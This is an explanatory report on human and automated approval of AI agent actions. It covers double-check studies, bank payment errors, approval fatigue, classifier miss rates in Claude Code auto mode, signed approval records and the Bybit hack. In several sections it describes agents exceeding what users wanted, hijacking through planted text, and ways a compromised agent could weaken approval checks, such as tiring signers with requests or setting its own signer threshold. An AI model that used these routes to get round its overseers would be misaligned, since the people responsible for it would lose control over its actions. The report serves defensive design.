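Where policy required a double-check, doses that received one had 11% lower odds of an error than doses that did not. The margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had no effect. They may also have helped, but with only 231 doses lacking a complete double-check, the comparison group may have been too small to show it. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to judge that method. Where policy left the choice to the nurses, double-checked doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses who chose to check may have been more careful or less rushed to begin with, so the second check may not explain the difference. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

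The rest of the hospital evidence is thin. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, which varied in quality and included three randomised trials. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to stop 29 errors at the double-check and stopped none. In 14 of those cases, they went over the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

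### Two bank errors that passed every signer

Three people approved Citibank's $894 million payment to Revlon's lenders, under a procedure the bank called "six-eye" approval. One employee entered the transaction, another checked the entry, and a senior manager gave the final approval. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described the process in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

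To send the $7.8 million of interest, the staff entered the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They meant to divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to the software's manual, they had to enter that account in three fields. They filled in only one because all three people believed one was enough, so the software sent the principal out with the interest. *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (East & Partners, 2022) summarises the 2022 appeals court ruling for Citi. That ruling concerned whether the lenders could keep the money, so it gives no reason to doubt this account of the approvals.

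This is an example of a bad request that looks sound to everybody. A fourth approver with the same belief about the software would have approved it too. Someone who saw the total about to leave the bank, rather than the fields on the entry screen, would have had a much better chance of catching the error, because $894 million is more than 100 times the interest due.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, traced the error to a workaround. In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four transactions, worth $280 in total, for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used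 back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

The official assigned to check the entry missed the error too, and the bank processed the transfer at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the transfer several hours later, and no money left Citi.

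The employee who caught the error was looking at balances rather than the payment, which gave them a different kind of evidence from what the earlier checkers had seen. An entry of that size must have stood out. But the employee found the error only after the transfer had posted. If an agent had sent a smaller sum to a fraudster's account at another bank, catching it after 90 minutes might have been too late.

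Citi did not confirm the amount. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports a Citi spokesperson's statement that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. If so, software protected the bank better than the two people did. A rule that rejects any amount larger than the invoice would also catch this kind of error. A company should put that rule in the gateway before it adds another signer.

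Citi has made other large errors. An internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at the bank in 2024, down from 13 the year before. A near miss here means the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can tell from public data how often two people approve a bad payment across the industry.

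### Making the second check independent

Two checks are independent when whatever causes one signer to miss an error does not also cause the other to miss it. Two names in a log are poor evidence of independence. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital practice, notes that staff can document a double-check that was neither independent nor attentive.

The easiest improvement is to hide each signer's decision from the other until both have decided. The gateway can send the request to both people at once, which also saves time. Hiding the decisions matters most when one signer has a strong reputation or a senior job. In a laboratory study of document checking that Cymek describes, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable reviewer, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Interviews with hospital staff also suggest that double-checkers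 tend to defer to authority, so a junior accountant who can see the finance director's approval may be reluctant to refuse.

Automatic checks can have the same effect as a trusted colleague. In the experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already reviewed the boards, according to Gizmodo. A green tick reading "all automatic checks passed" at the top of an approval screen could well make a signer miss more problems too. The company can still run those checks and block any action that fails, but it should hide the passes until the signer has decided.

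Hiding each signer's decision from the other does not help when both read the same misleading page, as in the Revlon case. The signers also need different evidence, and at least one needs a source the agent did not produce. For the supplier payment, that could be the bank's record of the account holder's name, or a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

Each signer should also know that someone will review their individual record. In the 2018 monitoring experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore the advantage of a pair. A company can try this with very little effort. It should record which signer approved or refused each request, and tell both signers when an approved request turns out to be bad. Telling them that "the team" missed something would probably recreate the condition in which people loafed.

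### Two-party control at AI companies

Anthropic argued in July 2023 that AI developers should use two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. It wanted tighter security mainly to prevent theft and misuse of the models, and said two-party control defends against both skilled outside attackers and insiders. It also argued that AI startups without a large firm's resources could adopt the practice.

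That argument is mainly about stopping one dishonest or compromised person, so the disappointing studies of error-catching do not refute it. Even if a coworker barely reads an access request, a thief still has to involve somebody else and leave a record. Anthropic said it was still putting its own two-party controls in place, and it published no figures on what they had prevented.

The recommendation also assumes that both parties are people. If an AI agent requests access, a person can still review the request. Review by another copy of the same model protects the company much less, because both copies have the same weaknesses and text that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

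### Who should sign

Whoever proposes an action never signs it, and the proposer may be a person rather than the agent. If the finance manager tells the agent to pay an invoice, the manager is effectively proposing that payment, so a deputy should sign in the manager's place. Anyone who can rewrite the agent's instructions should not sign either. Otherwise one person could have the agent draft a payment and then sign it.

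Signers should have different roles. In the supplier example, the finance manager and the finance director work in one department and read the same screen. The company could give them separate questions to answer, and for other actions choose people from different departments:

| Action | One signer confirms | The other signer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier $250,000 | Finance manager: the order exists and the goods arrived | Finance director: the account belongs to the supplier and the total is right |
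| Change a supplier's bank details | Purchasing manager: the supplier's usual contact asked for the change | Finance manager: the supplier confirmed it on a phone number already on file |
| Delete a customer database | Product manager: nobody still needs the data | Database engineer: the command targets the right database and a backup restores |

If each signer answers only one question, each part of the request gets only one check, and the 96% figure no longer applies. It is worth having both signers check the fact most likely to be wrong, such as the account number, each against a different source.

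The company needs to name deputies in advance. A manager who picks a substitute during a busy afternoon will tend to pick whoever is nearby, and that person may know nothing about supplier contracts. Under a plain 2 of 3 rule, a deputy can also undo the separation of roles, since two people from finance could approve a payment without anybody from purchasing. The company can prevent this by naming two people in each department and requiring one signature from each department. This takes a fourth trained person, but each department then answers in time in 99% of cases and both do in 98%, slightly better than under the 2 of 3 rule.

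Absences are usually related. If all four people attend the same Monday meeting, the 98% figure will be wrong every Monday morning. Deputies help most when they work different hours or take holidays at different times.

An AI agent may hold one of the keys that release an action, as long as AI systems never hold enough keys to release it by themselves. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes this arrangement for shared cryptocurrency accounts, which release money only after a set number of key holders approve. Safe recommends giving the agent one key and requiring approval from 2 of 3, 3 of 5 or 5 of 7 key holders, including at least one person. Because approval never requires every key, the account stays usable if somebody loses one.

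When an agent holds a key, the threshold overstates how many people must approve. In the 2 of 3 example, the agent signs its own proposal and either of two people can complete it. Counting only people, this is a 1 of 2 scheme, which catches 80% of bad requests under the earlier assumptions, not 96%. To require two people, the threshold has to equal the number of keys held by AI systems plus two. Safe's 3 of 5 arrangement does this with one agent key, since at least two of the four people must approve. If the company later gives a second agent one of the five keys, the same threshold guarantees approval by only one person. In a 2 of 3 scheme, two agents with keys could empty the account without any person's approval.

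Safe acknowledges that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours. It also claims that nobody can compromise the account by persuading the agent to make a malicious transaction, but this is true only as long as the human signers refuse to approve such transactions.

### Emergency access

Sometimes waiting for a second signature does more harm than acting without it. For example, a faulty job might be corrupting customer records at 3 a.m. when only one signer is awake, and the only repair might be a deletion that needs two signatures. UT Austin's "break-glass" path, described earlier, would let that signer go ahead alone. The company has to decide in advance who may use such a path and for what.

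Any signer, acting alone, should be able to pause the agent or withdraw its credentials without using the emergency path, because an unnecessary pause usually does far less harm than another hour of damage. The emergency path is for actions that change something, such as the deletion at 3 a.m.

In an emergency, a person signing alone should log in again with a stronger check, write down the reason, and approve one specific action. The permission should expire within an hour. All the other signers should get an alert immediately, so that a colleague can object if an attacker is using a stolen account. The agent must not be able to open this emergency path itself, since an agent under an attacker's influence can describe any payment as urgent. Few payments are emergencies, and fraudsters often invent deadlines, so the company might exclude payments to new bank accounts from the path and set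 a maximum amount for everything else.

People also need to practise using the emergency screen. Citigroup's $81 trillion entry came through a back-up screen that staff rarely used, and an emergency screen is likely to be just as unfamiliar. It should have the same amount limits as the normal route and show the same information about the action. Practising every few months on a harmless test record would reveal problems, such as a field full of zeros, before a tired engineer has to use the screen at night.

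Someone who neither proposed nor approved the action should review each use of the emergency path on the next working day, comparing the stated reason with what the action did. The reviewer should also count the uses. Under the earlier 2 of 2 assumptions, 190 of every 1,000 requests are not answered in time. If staff sent them all down the emergency path, nearly a fifth of the company's largest payments would lose their second check. With 2 of 3, the number falls to 28. If most uses follow an unanswered request rather than a real emergency, the company needs another deputy.

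## Keeping signers attentive

A second signer, a deputy or an emergency path helps only if people read what they approve. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they are asked to approve more requests. In a 2026 experiment with a coding agent, people's catch rate was far below the 60% and 80% assumed for the supplier payments.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic switched most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews each action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

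A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point in the session.

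The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six (about 5%) of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person clicking through routine prompts therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier.

Catch rates this low reduce the value of a signature. The $15 review of a $250,000 payment saved an average of $150 at a 60% catch rate. It saves $34 at 13.6% and only $12.50 at 5%, which is less than the review costs.

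Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. The better evidence is that many users avoid the prompts. About 62% have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

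*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that poor or missing user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched off the approval prompts and let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### How far the result reaches

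Anthropic published these figures while arguing for its own product. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They also saw many prompts, most of them routine. A finance director who gets three requests a day, each recorded under her name, has more reason to read them.

People have done much better in other experiments. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond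 the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of those seven. (Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant could simply have liked the idea of a lounge pass.)

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But about a third of the commands in the game were threats, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. People check more carefully when they expect to find a problem. A signer who sees one wrong payment in 1,000 is closer to Anthropic's testers in this respect, even if she has more at stake and fewer requests to read. None of these experiments measured a named signer facing a rare, large request, so a company has to measure its own signers' catch rate instead of relying on the rates in these studies.

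Anthropic doesn't stretch its result to the most serious actions either. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### How good the automated reviewer is

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, and a fraudulent email never reaches it. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

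Together, the two checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from Anthropic's staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

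In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts they wrote, each with a clear goal but an unclear target, extent or risk. They judged the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (uncertainty range 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without classifier review. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

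Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload, and do not claim that the two figures contradict each other. They published in April 2026. In August, Anthropic reported changes that cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks like those the safety company Apollo Research had used against it. This result doesn't show how the newer version handles ambiguous requests.

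Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through planted text succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without permission checks, so the test measures the models' own resistance more than the classifier's effect. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts do not make people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hijacking. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary steps for running a test.

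Automated review works best when it can compare the action with something definite. For a payment, it can check the account on file and the amount on the invoice. An instruction like "Tidy up the old supplier records" doesn't specify which records to delete, so the gateway should either make the user name them or send the deletion to a person for review.

### An attention budget

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, and 2% of the actions need a signature. That makes 20 requests an hour. If a proper review takes four minutes, those requests need 80 minutes of review. A single signer who did nothing else could handle only 15 requests an hour, so she would fall five further behind every hour unless she cut each review to three minutes.

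Signers also have other work. If each can spare 15 minutes an hour, the number of signers depends heavily on the threshold:

| Actions needing a signature | Requests per hour | Minutes of review per hour | Signers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 200 | 14 |
| 2% | 20 | 80 | 6 |
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 8 | 1 |

These figures assume one signature per action. If every request needed two, 2% would take 160 minutes an hour and 11 signers.

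Raising the threshold lets some errors through without review, but it can still prevent more losses. Suppose 15 of the 20 hourly requests are payments of $20,000 and five are payments of $100,000, and one payment in 1,000 is wrong. The average loss without review is $800 an hour, of which $500 comes from the five large payments. If signers reviewing all 20 are so rushed that they catch 30% of errors, they save $240 an hour. If they review only the five large payments and catch 60%, they save $300 while doing a quarter of the reviews. I invented both catch rates, but if the 60% rate holds, reviewing everything saves more only when the busier signers catch more than 37.5% of errors.

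*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. With that number set at 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%. This result follows from Turan's assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers.

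### Remedies and their support

**Fewer and larger decisions.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the idea, but Yan found that fewer prompts do not automatically make people stricter. One group in that study set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, yet they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a longer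 period.

Larger decisions also give signers more context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A change of bank details and a payment the next day can each look normal, but a signer who sees them together may notice the fraud. However, a signer can miss one bad payment in the middle of a batch of 40, so the screen should list new accounts and unusual amounts first.

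**Automated screening first.** Another group in Yan's study saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. The model referred all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 that the task required. Screening saved the participants work but did not make them safer, as they still approved 46% of the overreach actions.

A company should therefore let the screen refuse outright any action that breaks a definite rule, such as a payment to an account that is not on file. If a screen catches 89% of bad actions but only refers them to signers, who refuse 54% of those referred, the two together stop 48% of bad actions.

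**Reviewing plans.** The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Anthropic did not test whether plan review catches dangerous actions more often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan protects the company only if the gateway then restricts the agent to that plan.

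**Planted test requests.** The company can use Anthropic's method on its own signers. It occasionally adds a false request to the queue, sets the gateway never to send it, and immediately tells any signer who approves it that it was a test. The evidence for this is indirect: expecting individual feedback restored people's effort in the paired monitoring experiments, and players in a game caught more threats when threats were common. Neither result shows that planted requests keep signers alert for months. Each test also uses four minutes of the attention budget.

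**Limits per signer.** Players of the browser game and Anthropic's testers both missed more threats towards the end of a session. No study gives the right number of requests per signer, so a company has to pick a limit and adjust it as results from planted requests come in. Once a signer reaches the limit, further requests should go to a deputy or wait. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue.

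The gateway should also cap the number of requests that one agent can raise, and alert somebody to a sudden increase, because an attacker can deliberately tire a signer. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when the system referred 26%.

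A company should require signers to give a reason when they approve an action. Some agencies require written justification only from staff who override an algorithm, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists written justification among the measures that still need evaluation, but reports that people can make better use of an algorithm if they have to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Signers will soon type "OK" in an open text box, so a better prompt asks for something they have to look up, such as the date the supplier confirmed the account number.

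### Does a signature mainly shift the blame?

A signer who catches one dangerous request in seven has approved the other six under her own name. Critics of human oversight argue that her signature often gives the organisation somebody to blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator who is blamed for a system's failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. The paper's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

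She also describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that a driver "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click would have taken a moment and left the driver responsible for the manoeuvre.

Green makes a similar argument about government. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. The policies then make flawed systems look safe, and shift responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose the systems to the staff who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

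The law may not protect the operator either. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control room where the alerts are so much more reliable than the operator that it is rational always to follow them. The operator then contributes nothing of their own to the outcome, but a court may still hold them fully responsible. A signer with three minutes and only the agent's summary is in much the same position.

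The objection is strong, but it applies to some signatures more than others. Elish says that moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer instead of the technicians. Investigators had spent months looking into the causes by the time the accidents became public. A finance director who can refuse a payment, phone the supplier and change the approval process has far more control than a reactor operator facing misleading gauges. The objection is strongest when the signer is junior, has a long queue and has no practical way to refuse.

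Green doesn't want algorithms to run without people. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify that use in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval. A company can adopt the first two steps by testing its signers before relying on them and naming the manager who chose the threshold and the staffing.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether an organisation expects too much of the nearest operator, or gives them conflicting duties, before assigning blame. Planted test requests help answer that question. If a signer approves a fraudulent payment and her colleagues catch nine in ten similar tests, she may have been careless. If they catch only one in seven, the manager who designed the process is more responsible than she is.

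## Tying a signature to one exact action

It is fair to hold a signer responsible for a payment only if it matches the one she approved. Many companies could not show this. For example, a finance director clicks "approve" in a chat window, the chat tool stores a yes, and another program sends the money a few minutes later. As Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues point out in *Guarded Commits* (2026), a log entry recording Alice's approval does not identify what she approved. Each signer can instead sign a record of every detail that matters, and the execution gateway can refuse any action that differs from it.

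### How an approval and an action come apart

The details of an action can change after a person approves it. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who passes an identity check and approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping destination. The identity check still proves who the employee is, but she has not approved the revised order.

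An approval can also become outdated before the action runs. Suppose both signers approve the $250,000 payment on Friday and it waits in a queue until Monday. Over the weekend, the machine parts fail inspection and the company sends them back. The payment is still the one they approved, but the company no longer has a reason to make it.

If the approval stays valid after the payment, the agent can use it again, perhaps for next month's invoice of the same amount. In KedgeFlow, He and Yu designed single-use permissions to prevent this.

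The hardest case to detect is when a screen shows the signers one action while they sign another. The gateway's check then passes, because the action matches the record they signed.

### What the record contains

For the $250,000 payment, the record could look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Value | What the gateway can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Harrow Machine Parts Ltd | A payment to another company |
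| Account | The full account number | A payment to the same name at a different account |
| Amount | 250000.00 USD | A different sum or currency |
| Purpose | Invoice 4417, purchase order 2093 | Use of the approval for another invoice |
| Policy version | Supplier payments, version 12 | An approval under rules that no longer apply |
| Expiry | Signatures by 16:00; payment within five minutes of the last one | A payment that has waited too long |
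| One-time number | A random number of up to 39 digits | A second use of the same approval |

The payee and the account need separate fields because the fraudulent email in the supplier example kept the right name and changed only the account. The record also needs the whole account number. If it held only the last four digits, about one account in 10,000 would match. Two other useful fields are the agent that proposed the payment and the gateway that may carry it out. The gateway field prevents anyone from using a test system's approval on the live system.

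The expiry is the hardest field to set. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute permission is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. Five minutes works for one person at a screen, but two busy signers need longer. Suppose their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, with an average of ten minutes. With a 15-minute limit, each signer would answer in time for 78% of requests, but both would do so for only 60%. The other 40% would expire and return to the signers for another review.

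A company can avoid this by setting two limits, as in the table. The signers have a couple of hours to sign, and the gateway must send the payment within minutes of the last signature. The first signature may be nearly two hours old by then, so just before sending, the gateway should check that nobody has disputed the invoice or changed the supplier's details.

Two Internet-Drafts from the summer of 2026 define signed records of this kind. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes a protocol for asking people to authorise an agent's actions. Its only version so far, numbered 00, came out on 21 July and expires on 22 January 2027. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*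 (Schrock, 2026) defines the evidence an approval should leave. It reached version 12 in August and expires on 17 February 2027.

Both are individual proposals, not adopted standards, and each author works for a company that promotes that author's protocol. Schrock's draft changed substantially between versions 10 and 12, so a company that builds on either one should expect to revise its software.

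### How a changed digit makes the approval invalid

The gateway could compare the record and the payment field by field, but it must also verify that nobody changed the record after the signers saw it. It can do this by combining hashes with digital signatures.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "1" begins with 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins with d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

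A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a person. Each signer has two matching keys, which are large numbers. The signer creates signatures with the private key, which stays on their device. Anyone can have the public key, since it can only be used to check signatures.

This example uses tiny numbers to show the steps. Suppose a payment's fingerprint is the remainder after dividing its amount by 55, which for $250,000 is 25. The finance director's private key is 27. Her device raises 25 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 20, as her signature. Her public key is 3, so the gateway raises 20 to the third power and gets 8,000. The remainder after dividing by 55 is 25, which matches the fingerprint, so the gateway accepts the signature.

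Now the agent changes one digit and asks for $350,000. The fingerprint of the new amount is 35, but the signature still gives 25, so the gateway refuses. The agent cannot make a new signature without the private key.

Numbers this small give no real protection. A payment of $250,055 also has the fingerprint 25, so the old signature would pass. Anybody who notices that 55 is 5 times 11 can work out the private key. The number of possible SHA-256 hashes has 78 digits, and the numbers in real keys are far too large to factor. Kumaresan's draft uses the Ed25519 signature method, which has different arithmetic but also signs with a private key and checks with a public one.

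The signer's device and the gateway must also write out the record identically, because "250000" and "250000.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. Both drafts therefore require one fixed format for records. Schrock also requires software to reject a record that contains the same field twice. Otherwise, if a record listed two amounts, the signer's screen might show the first while the gateway paid the second.

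None of this catches a wrong account number that both signers have already accepted, as in the supplier fraud.

### The legal model: dynamic linking

European payment law already requires a small version of this record. Under Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, a bank that authenticates a customer for an online payment must use "dynamic linking". The customer must see the amount and the payee. The bank's software then generates an authentication code specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

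For a single payment, this covers two of the most important fields. It leaves out the purpose and the company's policy, which a bank could not judge anyway.

The rule for batches is looser. The code must be specific to the total amount and to the listed payees, but the wording doesn't tie each payee to an amount. Suppose a batch pays $240,000 to the parts maker and $10,000 to a cleaning firm. If somebody swapped the two amounts, the total and the payees would stay the same. A company that lets signers approve batches should therefore list each payee with its amount in the signed record.

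A company's bank may not apply dynamic linking to every payment. Article 17 lets banks skip this kind of authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the national authority is satisfied that they are at least as secure. An agent that pays suppliers may well use such a system. The regulation is still a useful precedent because it has made banks bind approvals to specific payments for millions of ordinary customers.

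### When the screen shows something else

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost approximately $1.5 billion on or about 21 February 2025, despite having several signers and genuine signatures. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a shared account run through Safe{Wallet}, software that released funds only after at least three signers approved. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the attackers tampered with the web page on which signers reviewed transactions and left the approval rule unchanged. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the account. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the planted code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so the software's other customers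 had little chance of noticing it first.

A gateway that compared the signed request with the executed one would have found that they matched. As with Citibank's Revlon payment, another signer looking at the same page would probably not have helped.

The signers had another source of information in their hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the signing key, but they approved without checking the full details on it, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends that signers run a verification script on a separate, secure computer and compare the hash it produces with the one on the hardware wallet, byte by byte.

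That would expose a false screen, but people are bad at comparing 64 meaningless characters several times a day. Comparing only the first eight is risky, because an attacker who can vary some unimportant detail of the transaction needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find a match, which a modern computer can do easily. For a supplier payment, the second screen should show the payee, account and amount in plain text.

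Schrock calls a misleading screen "the gravest risk in this protocol" and proposes several defences. The signing software must build its display from the exact record it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the company registers the screen layout as part of its policy, so a signature also covers how the software displays the record. Above a threshold the company sets, the signer must also see the amount and payee on a second screen that whoever runs the approval service does not control.

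In the supplier example, the gateway could send those details to the finance director's phone over a separate channel. An attacker would then have to falsify both displays. Schrock concedes that without a trusted display, whether the screen shows the true details depends on controls and audits, not on mathematics.

The screen also has to separate the agent's own words from the facts. Schrock lets the agent give a reason for its request, but limits it to 280 characters of plain text, labeled as unverified. Tsipursky would replace vague requests such as "Continue with agent action" with ones that state the recipient, the exact change, the money or data at stake and the consequences. The signer should also be able to ask a question or pass the decision to somebody with different authority instead of answering yes or no.

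### The counter-sign draft, step by step

Applied to the $250,000 payment, Kumaresan's protocol works as follows:

1. The agent writes an "intent" and signs it with its own key. The intent describes the action and lists the permitted signers, the number of approvals required, a timeout, and a default outcome if the time runs out. It is only a request, and gives the agent no authority to pay.
2. A coordinating service delivers the intent to the finance manager and the finance director. The service holds neither signer's key. Somebody who breaks into it can delay or lose the request, but cannot approve it.
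3. Each signer approves or rejects, and signs that decision with a separate key. The key can be a passkey on the signer's phone, in which case the private part never leaves the phone.
4. The gateway checks each signature and looks up the key in a register that links keys to people. A separate company key must vouch for every entry, so the coordinating service cannot enrol a fake finance director.
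5. The gateway counts the approvals. It needs two from different people, and it counts repeated approvals from one person only once. A single rejection ends the request, even if the other signer has already approved.
6. If nobody settles the request in time, the default outcome applies and the service signs a record of the timeout. When a request needs two or more approvals, the default cannot be approval.

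One of Kumaresan's worked examples is a supplier payment that needs one approval within ten minutes. The signer doesn't answer, so the payment is rejected by default and never runs. The signed timeout record lets an auditor tell an unanswered request from a lost one.

The veto lets an attacker with one stolen key block every payment. That is a nuisance, but much better than letting the attacker send payments, and the company will notice quickly when its suppliers complain.

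The draft also forbids approval by default only when a request needs more than one signer. A company could therefore set a single-signer payment to go ahead if the signer doesn't respond, and it should forbid this in its own policy before relying on the draft.

A more serious gap is that the agent's signed intent specifies the signers, the threshold and the default. The draft leaves policy to other software, and its verification steps do not check these settings against the company's rules. An attacker who controls the agent could ask for one signature instead of two, with approval as the default. The gateway must look up the required signers and threshold itself and reject any intent that differs.

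The supplier payment example also shows how a signed record can be too vague. Its visible fields describe the action as "release vendor payout" but don't include a payee, account or amount. If a company copied only those fields, the signatures would be valid for a payment of any size. Kumaresan presents the example as illustrative, and the complete format may include more fields.

### How the authorization-receipts draft differs

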